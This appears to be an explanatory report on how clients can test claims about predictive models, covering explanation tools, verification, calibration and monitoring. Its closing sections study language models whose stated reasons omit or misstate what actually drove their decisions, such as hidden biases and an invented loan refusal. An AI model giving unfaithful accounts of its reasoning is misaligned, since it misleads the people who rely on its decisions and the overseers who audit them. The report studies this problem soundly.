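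The feeling of understanding was even less reliable. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed when explanations were at their worst, although their accuracy as a group was then close to chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were weakly to moderately correlated with their accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly unrelated to it otherwise. Clients rarely know how correct their explanation is, so they can't tell when to rely on this feeling.

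The experiment differs greatly from a client meeting. Baer and colleagues chose curves so that participants would have no relevant expertise, while a lender knows a great deal about borrowers. That knowledge might help the lender notice a bad explanation, or it might lead the lender to fill gaps in the explanation with a familiar story. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would notice a faulty model.

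### Overlooking a bad model

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI relies on something irrelevant. A simulated AI judged from pictures whether people trespassing on railway tracks were in danger. It explained each judgment by showing other pictures that it treated as similar. If those pictures all had the same background, that meant the AI was using the background, which has nothing to do with the danger. Participants rated the AI more highly when it used relevant facts, such as the person's distance from the tracks. But they generally didn't mind if it also used the background, and sometimes they preferred it. Comparing pictures isn't much like reading a list of parameters, but a client could overlook an irrelevant parameter in the same way.

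*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles a sales presentation. Trust junk is material that makes people trust a model without telling them anything useful about it. The researchers built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which American lawyers need for their licence. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

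The researchers asked 83 members of the public to judge eight candidates each, with the model's prediction in view. They divided them into three groups:

- The baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and some background on the model, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it.
- Another group also saw accuracy statistics.
- The last group saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

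Everything on the screen was true, but the charts covered grades and test scores, which the model ignored. The real results of similar candidates concealed that the model failed every Black man.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted it more than the baseline group did, averaging 25.3 against 16.8. The groups with more information rated the model as fairer across race than the baseline group did, but their ratings for gender, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly from the baseline.

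In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. The baseline group had little to look at except the predictions. Across all the groups, three people partly identified what the model used, and nobody worked out the rule.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a real client would have more time and could ask questions. But the material they saw is familiar from business presentations: the developers' credentials, an accuracy figure with nothing to compare it to, and a lot of charts. Correll and colleagues left out importance scores because those would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender. An accurate list of significant parameters would have exposed this model at once, but it would not have exposed a model that relied on stand-ins for race and gender.

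### Data scientists and their own tools

Technical training helps less than one might hope. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave each of 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a model with a readable curve for each input, and five had SHAP charts for a model built from decision trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that pointed towards those faults.

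The researchers created one fault by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, even though the researchers had asked about the relationship between age and income. Three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten saw the problem with using a model from 1994 on current data, but they could have seen that without any charts.

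In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or the researchers had altered the explanations so they made no sense. More experienced participants were less inclined to do so.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-learning practitioners who had such tools with those who didn't. The 119 participants answered questions about a dataset and a model. One group had only ordinary code, two had static charts, and two had interactive dashboards. Those with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group with ordinary code, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

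The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and the question is which change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 would. Raising the age to 70 would not, because of the first-class ticket, but it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. Someone who has seen a chart of age and survival therefore has a plausible answer and little reason to test it.

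Participants found the interactive dashboards harder to use and still gave inaccurate answers. Prior experience with machine learning didn't seem to prevent this either. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical, which is a problem for a builder whose presentation is supposed to make the client confident.

Both studies tested people who build models, so their results apply most directly to the builder's own checks. Neither experiment supports a client's assumption that the builder would have spotted any fault in the charts.

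### Professionals reviewing real cases

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts doing their usual job. The analysts reviewed past purchases from a large online retailer, mostly ones the retailer's model had been unsure about. They could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

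An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations made their decisions more accurate. But half of its purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the cases the analysts normally review. The analysts also couldn't pass on difficult cases, and all mistakes counted equally, whatever the purchase was worth. Amarasinghe and colleagues fixed these problems and used 500 purchases for each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one that listed inputs at random and one that listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

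| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through mistakes | Average time per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and the model's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| The same, with random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

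The score alone made the analysts much faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without measurably improving their decisions, and the fake explanations did about as well. (Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time.)

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones in that they rated the information as much worse, and were less confident, when the explanations were fake. But they didn't pass on more cases to senior colleagues, and their decisions were no worse. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the score, but their results were no better.

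The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected their times. They also judged single purchases, while a client usually has to judge a whole model. Even so, they were experts with real data and a clear measure of success, and the main effect of a sensible-looking explanation was to make them more confident.

A larger experiment found much the same. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values and a few short reasons. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. The charts all had the same format but used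 eight definitions of a Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for absent inputs.

None of the eight definitions reliably improved people's accuracy. Three clearly raised their confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by roughly 50% to 60%. People tended to be less accurate when the model's own score was further off.

The researchers also found that the standard computer benchmarks for explanations did not predict people's reactions. Across all the reviews, no benchmark was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to read. Participants rated the definition that concentrated most on a few inputs as confusing, even though it also had the top score on a common fidelity test, which restores the most important inputs first and measures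 how quickly the model's certainty returns. The definition they found clearest fills in each absent input separately, which makes impossible cases especially likely. None of the definitions improved decisions, so no benchmark could have identified one that did.

### When explanations help

Some experiments have had better results, although not all of them show that the explanation helped. In a study of surgery by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists anticipated dangerously low blood oxygen better when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the doctors never saw the predictions alone, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

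*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. The researchers asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole in three conditions: unaided, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. They used the same criminal histories for Black and white men and women, so the criminal record could not explain any difference in how participants treated these groups.

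People who saw the bias charts made decisions that were significantly less biased by both ethnicity and sex than their unaided decisions, but only marginally fairer than decisions made with recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so no explanation method had found a real bias. The experiment suggests that people respond sensibly to a warning about bias if someone else has measured the bias correctly.

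In the successful cases, people could see the fault itself and compare it with something they already knew, as the doctors in the pneumonia project did when they spotted the asthma rule. The four data scientists who caught the false ages knew that income doesn't suddenly jump at 38, and the parole participants knew that ethnicity shouldn't affect the decision. A ranking of inputs would have shown only that age or ethnicity mattered. That is enough to reveal an input that shouldn't be in the model at all, such as race in the bar exam model, but not to reveal that the model is misusing an input that belongs there.

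### What to show the client

When clients are confused, builders often make the explanation friendlier. Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, turned SHAP results for a house-price model into short stories. Each story gave the prediction, explained which inputs had influenced it most, and ended with a conclusion written by a language model. Non-experts then rated the stories and ordinary SHAP plots, returning 379 valid questionnaires.

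Stories about why the model had not predicted a different price were easy to understand according to 76% of respondents, compared with 66% for the plots. For stories about what would happen if the house were different, the figures were 74% and 67%. Respondents also found both kinds of story more coherent than the plots, and a larger share called them useful.

Nobody had to predict a price or find an error, so these results measure how people felt about the explanations. In the experiment with the curves, such feelings were a poor guide to what people could do. A friendlier text can also contain less information. One of Chao and colleagues' example conclusions states that the analysis "resolves your doubt" by showing how the prediction came from conflicting influences, which could be written about almost any model, good or bad.

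*Are Metrics Enough?* (Suh, Appleby and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to a builder presenting a model to a client. The study draws on interviews with seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company, where the experts used predictive models but didn't build them. The data scientists talked mostly about performance metrics. The experts often didn't know what counted as a good value or how the metrics related to their work, and one said that people in her position would often be "too embarrassed" to admit they hadn't understood. All six experts wanted to know when the model would fail.

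About six months later, four of the experts returned to compare an existing model with a proposed replacement in two presentations. The first, on predicting cars' fuel consumption, gave them a table of standard metrics. The second, on predicting house prices, added definitions, a description of the data, charts, and cases where the new model did worse than the old one, with likely reasons. The experts then rated from 1 to 7 how much each addition had helped them interpret the models' performance.

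| Addition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of errors for different groups of cases | 7.0 |
| Examples of the new model's weaknesses | 6.75 |
| Description of the data | 6.5 |
| Scatterplot of predicted and actual values | 6.5 |
| Definitions of models and metrics | 6.25 |
| Histograms of predicted and actual values | 6.0 |
| Invitation to ask questions | 5.5 |
| Bar chart of individual errors | 2.75 |

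The two highest-rated additions showed where the models went wrong. For the lending model, a similar heatmap could compare predicted and actual defaults at different levels of debt and missed payments. If the extra rule overstated the risk for borrowers with both high debt and missed payments, the error would appear in one corner of the chart, as long as the lender had enough loans to such borrowers. One expert said seeing the weaknesses would help him decide whether a model was worth improving or a "straight no-go".

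Five of the six experts also preferred an interactive presentation, and one wanted to enter her own values instead of watching the data scientists enter theirs. Interactivity may not help, since the interactive dashboards in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues didn't lead to better answers. But exploring a dashboard is different from entering a case whose outcome you know. A loan officer who entered two missed payments and tried debt ratios of 40 and 42 would see the score jump by almost seven points, and could ask the builder why.

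The ratings come from four experts, who all saw the plainer presentation first and reported what they found helpful. The replacement was the better model in both presentations, so none of the experts had the chance to reject a bad one.

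## Tests that check what the parameter list claims

The claim "missed payments drive the score" is almost impossible to refute, because it fits any model that uses missed payments at all. The claim "if two applicants differ only in missed payments, the one with more never gets the lower score" is more useful, because a single pair of applicants could refute it.

Rewriting the list this way also gives the client something to verify in the strict sense. A client can't specify the weights of the small lending model, but it can specify how the scores must behave:

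| Builder's statement | Version that can fail | Result for the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with missed payments | One more missed payment never lowers the score | Holds |
| The score is a percentage risk | Every score is between 0 and 100 | Fails with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 0, which gives −2 |
| Missed payments are what gets people refused | Nobody without a missed payment scores above 25 | Fails for debt ratios above 67.5 |

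A loan officer can write such rules without knowing machine learning. Writing them before seeing the model is best, because people who have seen it tend to choose rules it already passes.

### Testing direction on sampled applicants

The simplest way to test a parameter's claimed direction is to take real applicants, add one missed payment to each, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the model. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on having a language model build decision trees, scores models this way, using an index that reaches +1 when every sampled case follows the rule being tested.

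This test would catch the swapped labels from the earlier example, but not the missing constant of 10. If the model also receives a two-year count of missed payments, the tester has to raise both counts together.

Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen applicants produce no violation. If one applicant in 1,000 produced a violation, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time, so the client can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This is good enough for many purposes, but unusual combinations of inputs rarely turn up in a random sample.

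### Proving direction for every applicant

For the lending model, nobody needs a sample. Subtracting the score with M missed payments from the score with one more gives:

score(M + 1, D) − score(M, D) = 5, plus 6 if M is 1 and D is above 40

The extra 6 points start at the second missed payment and remain as M rises, so each additional missed payment adds either 5 or 11 points. Raising the debt ratio from D to a higher value D′ adds 0.4(D′ − D), plus 6 if M is at least 2 and the increase crosses 40, so more debt never lowers the score either. This proves both rules for every possible applicant. The proof would still work if the 5 were a 1, so it doesn't show whether the scores are right.

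A person can't work through a model made of hundreds of decision trees by hand, but software can. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested models that predict where the ground will slide sideways after an earthquake liquefies the soil. The models used four inputs (groundwater depth, distance from a river bank or similar edge, slope, and strength of shaking) for 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The main model added up the outputs of 100 trees and made correct predictions for 82.5% of the test sites.

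Each tree is a set of nested if-then rules ending in a number. Together, the trees divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant output. Kumar translated the trees into logical formulas and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver either finds a case that breaks the rule being checked or proves that none exists.

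One rule was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The solver found a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g, a unit of acceleration, did lower it, by enough to turn an even chance into about 46%. A version retrained to obey the rule passed, and Kumar proved this in two ways. Comparing the whole model at two levels of shaking took 480 seconds. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds, and this is sufficient because a sum can't fall if none of its parts does. (A model that fails the quick check may still obey the rule, since a rise in one tree can make up for a fall in another.)

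Another rule was that the model should not predict sliding at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from an edge. Kumar tried every combination of 200 values for each input, 1.6 billion cases, and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations were in a strip five metres wide, just past the 2.5 km line, on almost flat ground. A client might reasonably ignore a strip that narrow, but the example shows that passing a large number of tests doesn't guarantee that a model follows a rule.

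The violations of a third rule were more serious. Kumar's rule was that the model should not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, but the model gave a 91% chance of sliding at a site where the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep. SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to distance, followed by shaking and slope, and ranked groundwater last. An engineer would probably have found that explanation sensible. The explanation was also accurate, because the model's fault was that groundwater had too little effect on the prediction. A list of significant parameters can't show that the model neglected an input that should have mattered.

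### How large a model the proofs can handle

Other tools check whether changing chosen inputs alone can reverse a decision, whatever the direction. A lender could use them to test the claim that no applicant's postcode decides the outcome. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a tool that handled models of up to 800 trees, including one trained on German credit data. On a single processor core, it answered each of their 1,290 questions about yes-or-no models within an hour. Those models had at most 22 inputs, so the results don't guarantee similar speed on a credit model with 300. The problem is also hard in theory, even when every tree has only one split, so some models may be too hard for any such tool.

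A solver that can choose any values may find a pair of applicants who could never exist. Varshney and colleagues therefore steer the search towards cases that resemble real data, which reduced the average distance to the nearest real case from 0.57 to 0.17 on their scale. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) measures how much of the input space is affected, not just whether any of it is, which would help a client tell a localized fault from a widespread one.

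For neural networks, most tools calculate limits on each layer's output over a whole range of inputs. If the limits on the final output satisfy the rule, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven such tools performed. Two sets of problems included rules about direction, among other properties. The first set involved predicting when aircraft components will wear out, using networks with 60,000 to 262,000 weights. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems. Its directional rules covered only limited changes around particular cases, not every possible input. The second set involved networks used inside computer systems, the largest with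 37 million weights. The best tool proved all 194 properties, and the runner-up proved 120.

One competitor, SobolBox, used sampling to judge whether a rule held. Under the strictest scoring, 55 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with seven for the other six tools combined. Two of those six also made mistakes, so a client who pays for a proof should ask which tool produced it.

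### Building the direction in

A builder can also enforce the direction of a parameter's effect during training with a monotonicity constraint. While building each tree, the training procedure rejects any split that would give applicants with more missed payments a lower score than otherwise identical applicants with fewer.

The loss of accuracy from constraining a model varies a great deal. When Kumar constrained groundwater, distance and shaking, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. Predicting no sliding anywhere would have been right about 58% of the time. The constrained model followed the shaking rule but still broke the others, because a constraint on direction can't set a limit such as "no sliding above 5 metres". None of the 33 models Kumar trained both exceeded 80% accuracy and followed every rule. The Christchurch data apparently contain many patterns that contradict the rules. Since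 the test sites come from the same earthquake, the test can't show whether those patterns would recur in the next one.

In credit, monotonicity constraints seem to reduce predictive performance much less. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. On the two large datasets, with about 150,000 and a million loans, the constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. Their effect on how well predicted risks matched actual default rates varied more, so builders should check this match again after adding constraints.

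Constraints can damage a good model if the expected direction is wrong. The diabetes model from the earlier example has to lower its estimate after a bigger breakfast, and a constraint against this would make it worse. A constraint also changes what the client can learn from the list. If the builder has prevented missed payments from lowering the risk, the fact that they raise it is no longer evidence of what the model found in the data.

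### Testing what a model relies on

To test whether a model relies on debt, a client can set every applicant's debt ratio to 30 and count how many decisions change. If the client also has outcomes, permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when the input's values are shuffled among applicants. If shuffling changes the scores a lot but doesn't make the predictions worse, the model relies on an input that doesn't help it predict.

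The same test can check a claim that the model ignores an input such as postcode, but it can't show whether other inputs act as proxies for postcode.

In text, the builder often doesn't know which patterns to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure that finds candidates and then checks whether a model uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they had trained to read a pair of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained for this task are known to take shortcuts, such as guessing "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not". The procedure has four steps:

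1. **Propose patterns.** A larger language model reads examples without their correct answers and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can test any example.
2. **Check the data.** A pattern survives if it is associated with one of the answers in part of the data and again in the rest. This and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. **Screen the model.** The test looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct answer, and measures how often the model still gives the answer that goes with the pattern. It compares this rate with the rate for pairs without the pattern.
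4. **Edit the examples.** A language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The pattern counts as confirmed if this lowers the model's probability for the suspected answer by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

The third step uses a two-proportion test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 60 of 400 pairs with a negation word (15%) and 30 of 600 without one (5%). The overall rate is 9%, and:

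z = (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/400 + 1/600)) = 5.4

The procedure requires a p-value below 0.01 (a z above about 2.3), so this pattern would pass easily. But pairs with negation words may also be longer or harder to understand, which could explain the errors. The fourth step is meant to rule this out. For example, if the first sentence is "The shop was shut all day", the edit might change the second from "The shop did not shut" to "The shop stayed open". The sentences still contradict each other, so a model that understood them should be about as confident as before.

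All 10 patterns passed the statistical screening for both models, but the edits confirmed 9 for BERT and only 6 for RoBERTa. A builder who had stopped after the screening would have listed the same 10 shortcuts for both models. Training BERT to depend less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy by up to 12.6 points, to 65%, on a set of sentences designed so that such shortcuts fail, which is good evidence that the shortcuts had been harming its performance.

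The negative results are less convincing. The pattern most strongly associated with an answer in the data, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test for both models. Its reported average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 for negation words. It failed because only 27 original examples had usable edits, compared with 421 for negation. By Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, a test that small would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. They take the failure as a sign that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, which is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it.

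They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where words like "terrible" go with negative reviews for a good reason. They tested 13 such patterns and confirmed none, which they count as a success. However, the edited reviews were still negative, so the model could rely on their other words. The model may still use words like "terrible", so the result shows only that the test doesn't flag every association.

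A person checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. A full run cost less than $10 in language model fees.

A lender could adapt this procedure to short credit histories, but would have to change it, because whether a borrower defaults is partly luck, unlike whether two sentences contradict each other. If short histories do go with more defaults, a good model will give these applicants higher risk scores, including those who later repay. Testing the model only on borrowers who repaid would therefore make a good model look biased. The lender should instead compare predicted and actual default rates among people with short histories, then change the history length in their files to see how much the score depends on it.

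### Comparing scores with outcomes

Builders normally hold back part of their data to compare the model's scores with actual outcomes. But if a builder tries 30 models on the same held-back loans and delivers the one that does best, that model's result is partly due to luck. The client can avoid this by sending the builder only the inputs for some loans and comparing the returned scores with outcomes the builder has never seen.

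These loans should also be more recent than the training data, because loans from the same months share the same economy, products and often data errors. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions both kinds of test, out-of-sample and out-of-time. The inputs must be those available on the day of the application, to avoid the earlier mistake of counting missed payments on the loan itself. The safest method is to save each applicant's inputs and score that day, then wait for the loan's outcome.

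Suppose the client does this for 1,000 approved loans. The average predicted risk was 12%, so the client expected 120 defaults, but 180 borrowers defaulted, or 18%. If 12% were right, the standard error of the default rate would be:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 0.0103, or 1.03 percentage points

The 6-point gap is about 5.8 standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. The model is miscalibrated, meaning its predicted risks don't match the actual default rates. Its list of significant parameters would still be missed payments and debt, both with effects in the expected direction.

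This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession. If the correlation between defaults on any two loans were only 0.01, the standard error would rise to about 3.4 points and the gap would shrink to 1.8 standard errors. Either way, the scores were too low for these loans, but with that correlation a bad year could explain the gap, and the formula might still be right on average over many years.

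Before correcting the model, the client should find out where the gap comes from. Suppose the loans break down like this:

| Average predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 500 | 30 | 32 | 6.4% |
| 14% | 300 | 42 | 54 | 18% |
| 24% | 200 | 48 | 94 | 47% |

Most of the error is among the borrowers just under the refusal line. Adding 6 points to every score would correct the average but make the scores less accurate in the lowest group, where they were nearly right. A different model could overstate some risks and understate others by the same amount, and its average would look perfect.

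A model that gave every applicant the true average risk would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refuse, so the client should also compare the vendor's model with simpler ones on the same loans. In the earlier example without the extra rule, a model that used only missed payments would have an average squared error of 1,259, compared with 1,223 for one that also used debt. Debt clearly helps, but if a vendor's model with 300 inputs had an error of 1,220, the client could reasonably ask the vendor to justify the other 298.

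The most relevant comparison is with the client's current method. To find out whether the model improves results, the lender can use the model to decide a randomly chosen half of its applications, decide the rest in the usual way, and compare profits.

### Late outcomes and refused applicants

A two-year loan takes two years to produce a full result. If the client counts every unfinished loan as repaid, a bad model can look good for a long time. Suppose the model predicted that 12% of borrowers would default over two years, and 9% have defaulted after one. If half of all defaults on earlier loans came in the first year, the final default rate is likely to be about 18%. The client should compare loans of the same age.

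Changes in a model's inputs can reveal a problem before outcomes are known. If banks stopped recording some missed payments, as in the earlier example, the share of applicants with no missed payments would jump within weeks, long before anyone defaulted. A client who monitors the inputs as well as the results would notice and could ask why. It helps to agree in advance how large a change or calibration gap will trigger a review. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks generally respond to meaningful deviations by considering whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. If a bank has to use a model before validation is finished, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

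Refused applicants are a harder problem, because the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. Anyone with two missed payments and a debt ratio above 40 scores more than 30, so the lender refuses every applicant to whom the extra 6-point rule applies. The lender therefore cannot use loans made with the model to find out whether that rule is wrong.

Loans made before the lender used the model can help a little. But staff who approved such borrowers probably had a reason, such as a guarantor, so those borrowers may have been safer than the people the model now refuses. The lender can also use approved applicants with similar inputs to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. Here no approved applicants have both problems, so the estimate would depend on assumptions the lender couldn't check.

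The most reliable solution is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse, but this is expensive. The extra rule changes the decision only for applicants with exactly two missed payments and a debt ratio between 40 and 42.5, whose predicted risk is about 31% with the rule and 25% without it. Telling these two rates apart by two standard errors would take more than 200 loans, of which 50 to 70 would default. A small lender might sensibly drop the rule instead, since it rests on very little data and affects few people.

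### What each test needs from the builder

Builders are often willing to let clients send in cases and receive scores, which is called query access, even if they won't share anything else. Many of the tests need no more than that:

| Test | What the client needs |
|---|---|
| Direction and limits on sampled cases | Query access |
| Effect of changing an input on scores | Query access |
| Effect of changing an input on accuracy | Query access and outcomes |
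| Calibration and comparison with a simple model | Scores and outcomes for loans the builder hasn't seen |
| Monitoring | Saved inputs, scores and later outcomes |
| Proof for every possible input | The model itself, including its weights |
| Retraining without an input, or with a constraint | The training data and code |
| Check for errors in how the builder prepared the data | The training data and code |

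A client with query access and its own loan records can test direction, reliance, calibration and accuracy. It can't prove that a rule always holds or find out how the builder counted missed payments in the training data. A client that can't get the weights can write the rules and ask the builder, or an independent firm under a confidentiality agreement, to try to prove that the model always follows them.

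The client also needs to know that it is testing the model it will use. A contract can require the builder to number every version of the model, return that number with each score, and announce any retraining.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table relates the six meanings of "the algorithm works" to the parameter list and the tests, on the assumption that the list describes the model correctly.

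| What "works" means | What the parameter list supports | Tests that can support it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code follows its specification | Nothing | Scores worked out by hand, directional tests, proofs | Whether the specification is right |
| The model predicts well on new cases | A reason to expect it, at most | Unseen and later loans, calibration, comparison with a simple model | How refused applicants would have behaved |
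| Its design and reasons are defensible | Part of the claim; it can also expose an unacceptable input | Directional and reliance tests, calibration within groups | Whether the data and assumptions are defensible, which takes a critical review |
| It keeps working as conditions change | A weak reason to expect it | Monitoring of inputs and outcomes | Changes that haven't happened yet |
| A particular decision was right | Nothing | A check of the applicant's records, and a new score if they were wrong | Whether this applicant would have repaid |
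| Using it improves the client's results | Nothing | A trial with randomly assigned applications | Whether the improvement will last |

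## Decisions made by language models

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. For each application, the model reads the form, the bank statements and the applicant's letter, then writes "approve" or "refuse" and a paragraph of reasons. The builder no longer has a short list of inputs to show the client, because the content and wording of any sentence in the file could affect the decision. The model also has billions of weights, and no single weight represents missed payments.

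The builder has three possible substitutes for a parameter list:

| Substitute | What the builder computes | What it can show a client |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Nothing, since the model writes them itself | An account that may or may not match what affected the decision |
| Attribution | A score for each word or passage | Which parts of the text one particular output depended on, according to one method |
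| Edit test | How often the decision changes when one fact in the file changes | Whether that fact affects the decision |

### One refused application

In an invented example, a loan applicant has one missed payment and a debt ratio of 38%. Under the old formula, the applicant would have scored 18.2 and got the loan. The applicant's letter includes the sentence "A debt adviser helped me write this." The language model refuses the loan, with the explanation that a debt ratio of 38% leaves too little room for repayments. Any loan officer would find this explanation reasonable.

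The builder then changes one thing in the file at a time. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the builder runs each version 30 times.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 |
| Debt ratio lowered to 28 | 26 |
| Sentence about the debt adviser removed | 6 |
| Letter reworded, with the same facts | 25 |

The differences between 27, 26 and 25 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 6 is too large for that. An applicant who believed the stated reason would pay off debts, apply again and probably get another refusal. The lender might also be unhappy to learn that it penalises people for getting advice.

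### How far to trust stated reasons

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a changed fact when, and only when, that fact influenced the decision. The invented explanation fails both ways because it cites debt and omits the adviser.

Real explanations are often better than this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model made a yes-or-no choice about one case and explained it. Five predictor models then guessed the model's answer for a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. In most of the datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two inputs.

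For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

(82.05 − 72.5) / (100 − 72.5) = 35%

Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, because they were already more accurate without explanations.

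Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Sensitive attributes were less of a problem in the income data. Changing someone's sex, race or age between the two cases didn't make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education made one 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely (the paper gives both figures). This is reassuring about the explanations, but it doesn't show that the models ignored sex and race.

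Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These replacements achieved 28% to 33% of the possible gain, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it is small. Most of the benefit seems to come from a competent account of why any model might give that answer, and a client's own expert could supply roughly that.

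### What stated reasons leave out

An explanation can help predict most decisions but omit a factor that changes a few of them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions in seven models that decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter and write paired versions of each file. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly but the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

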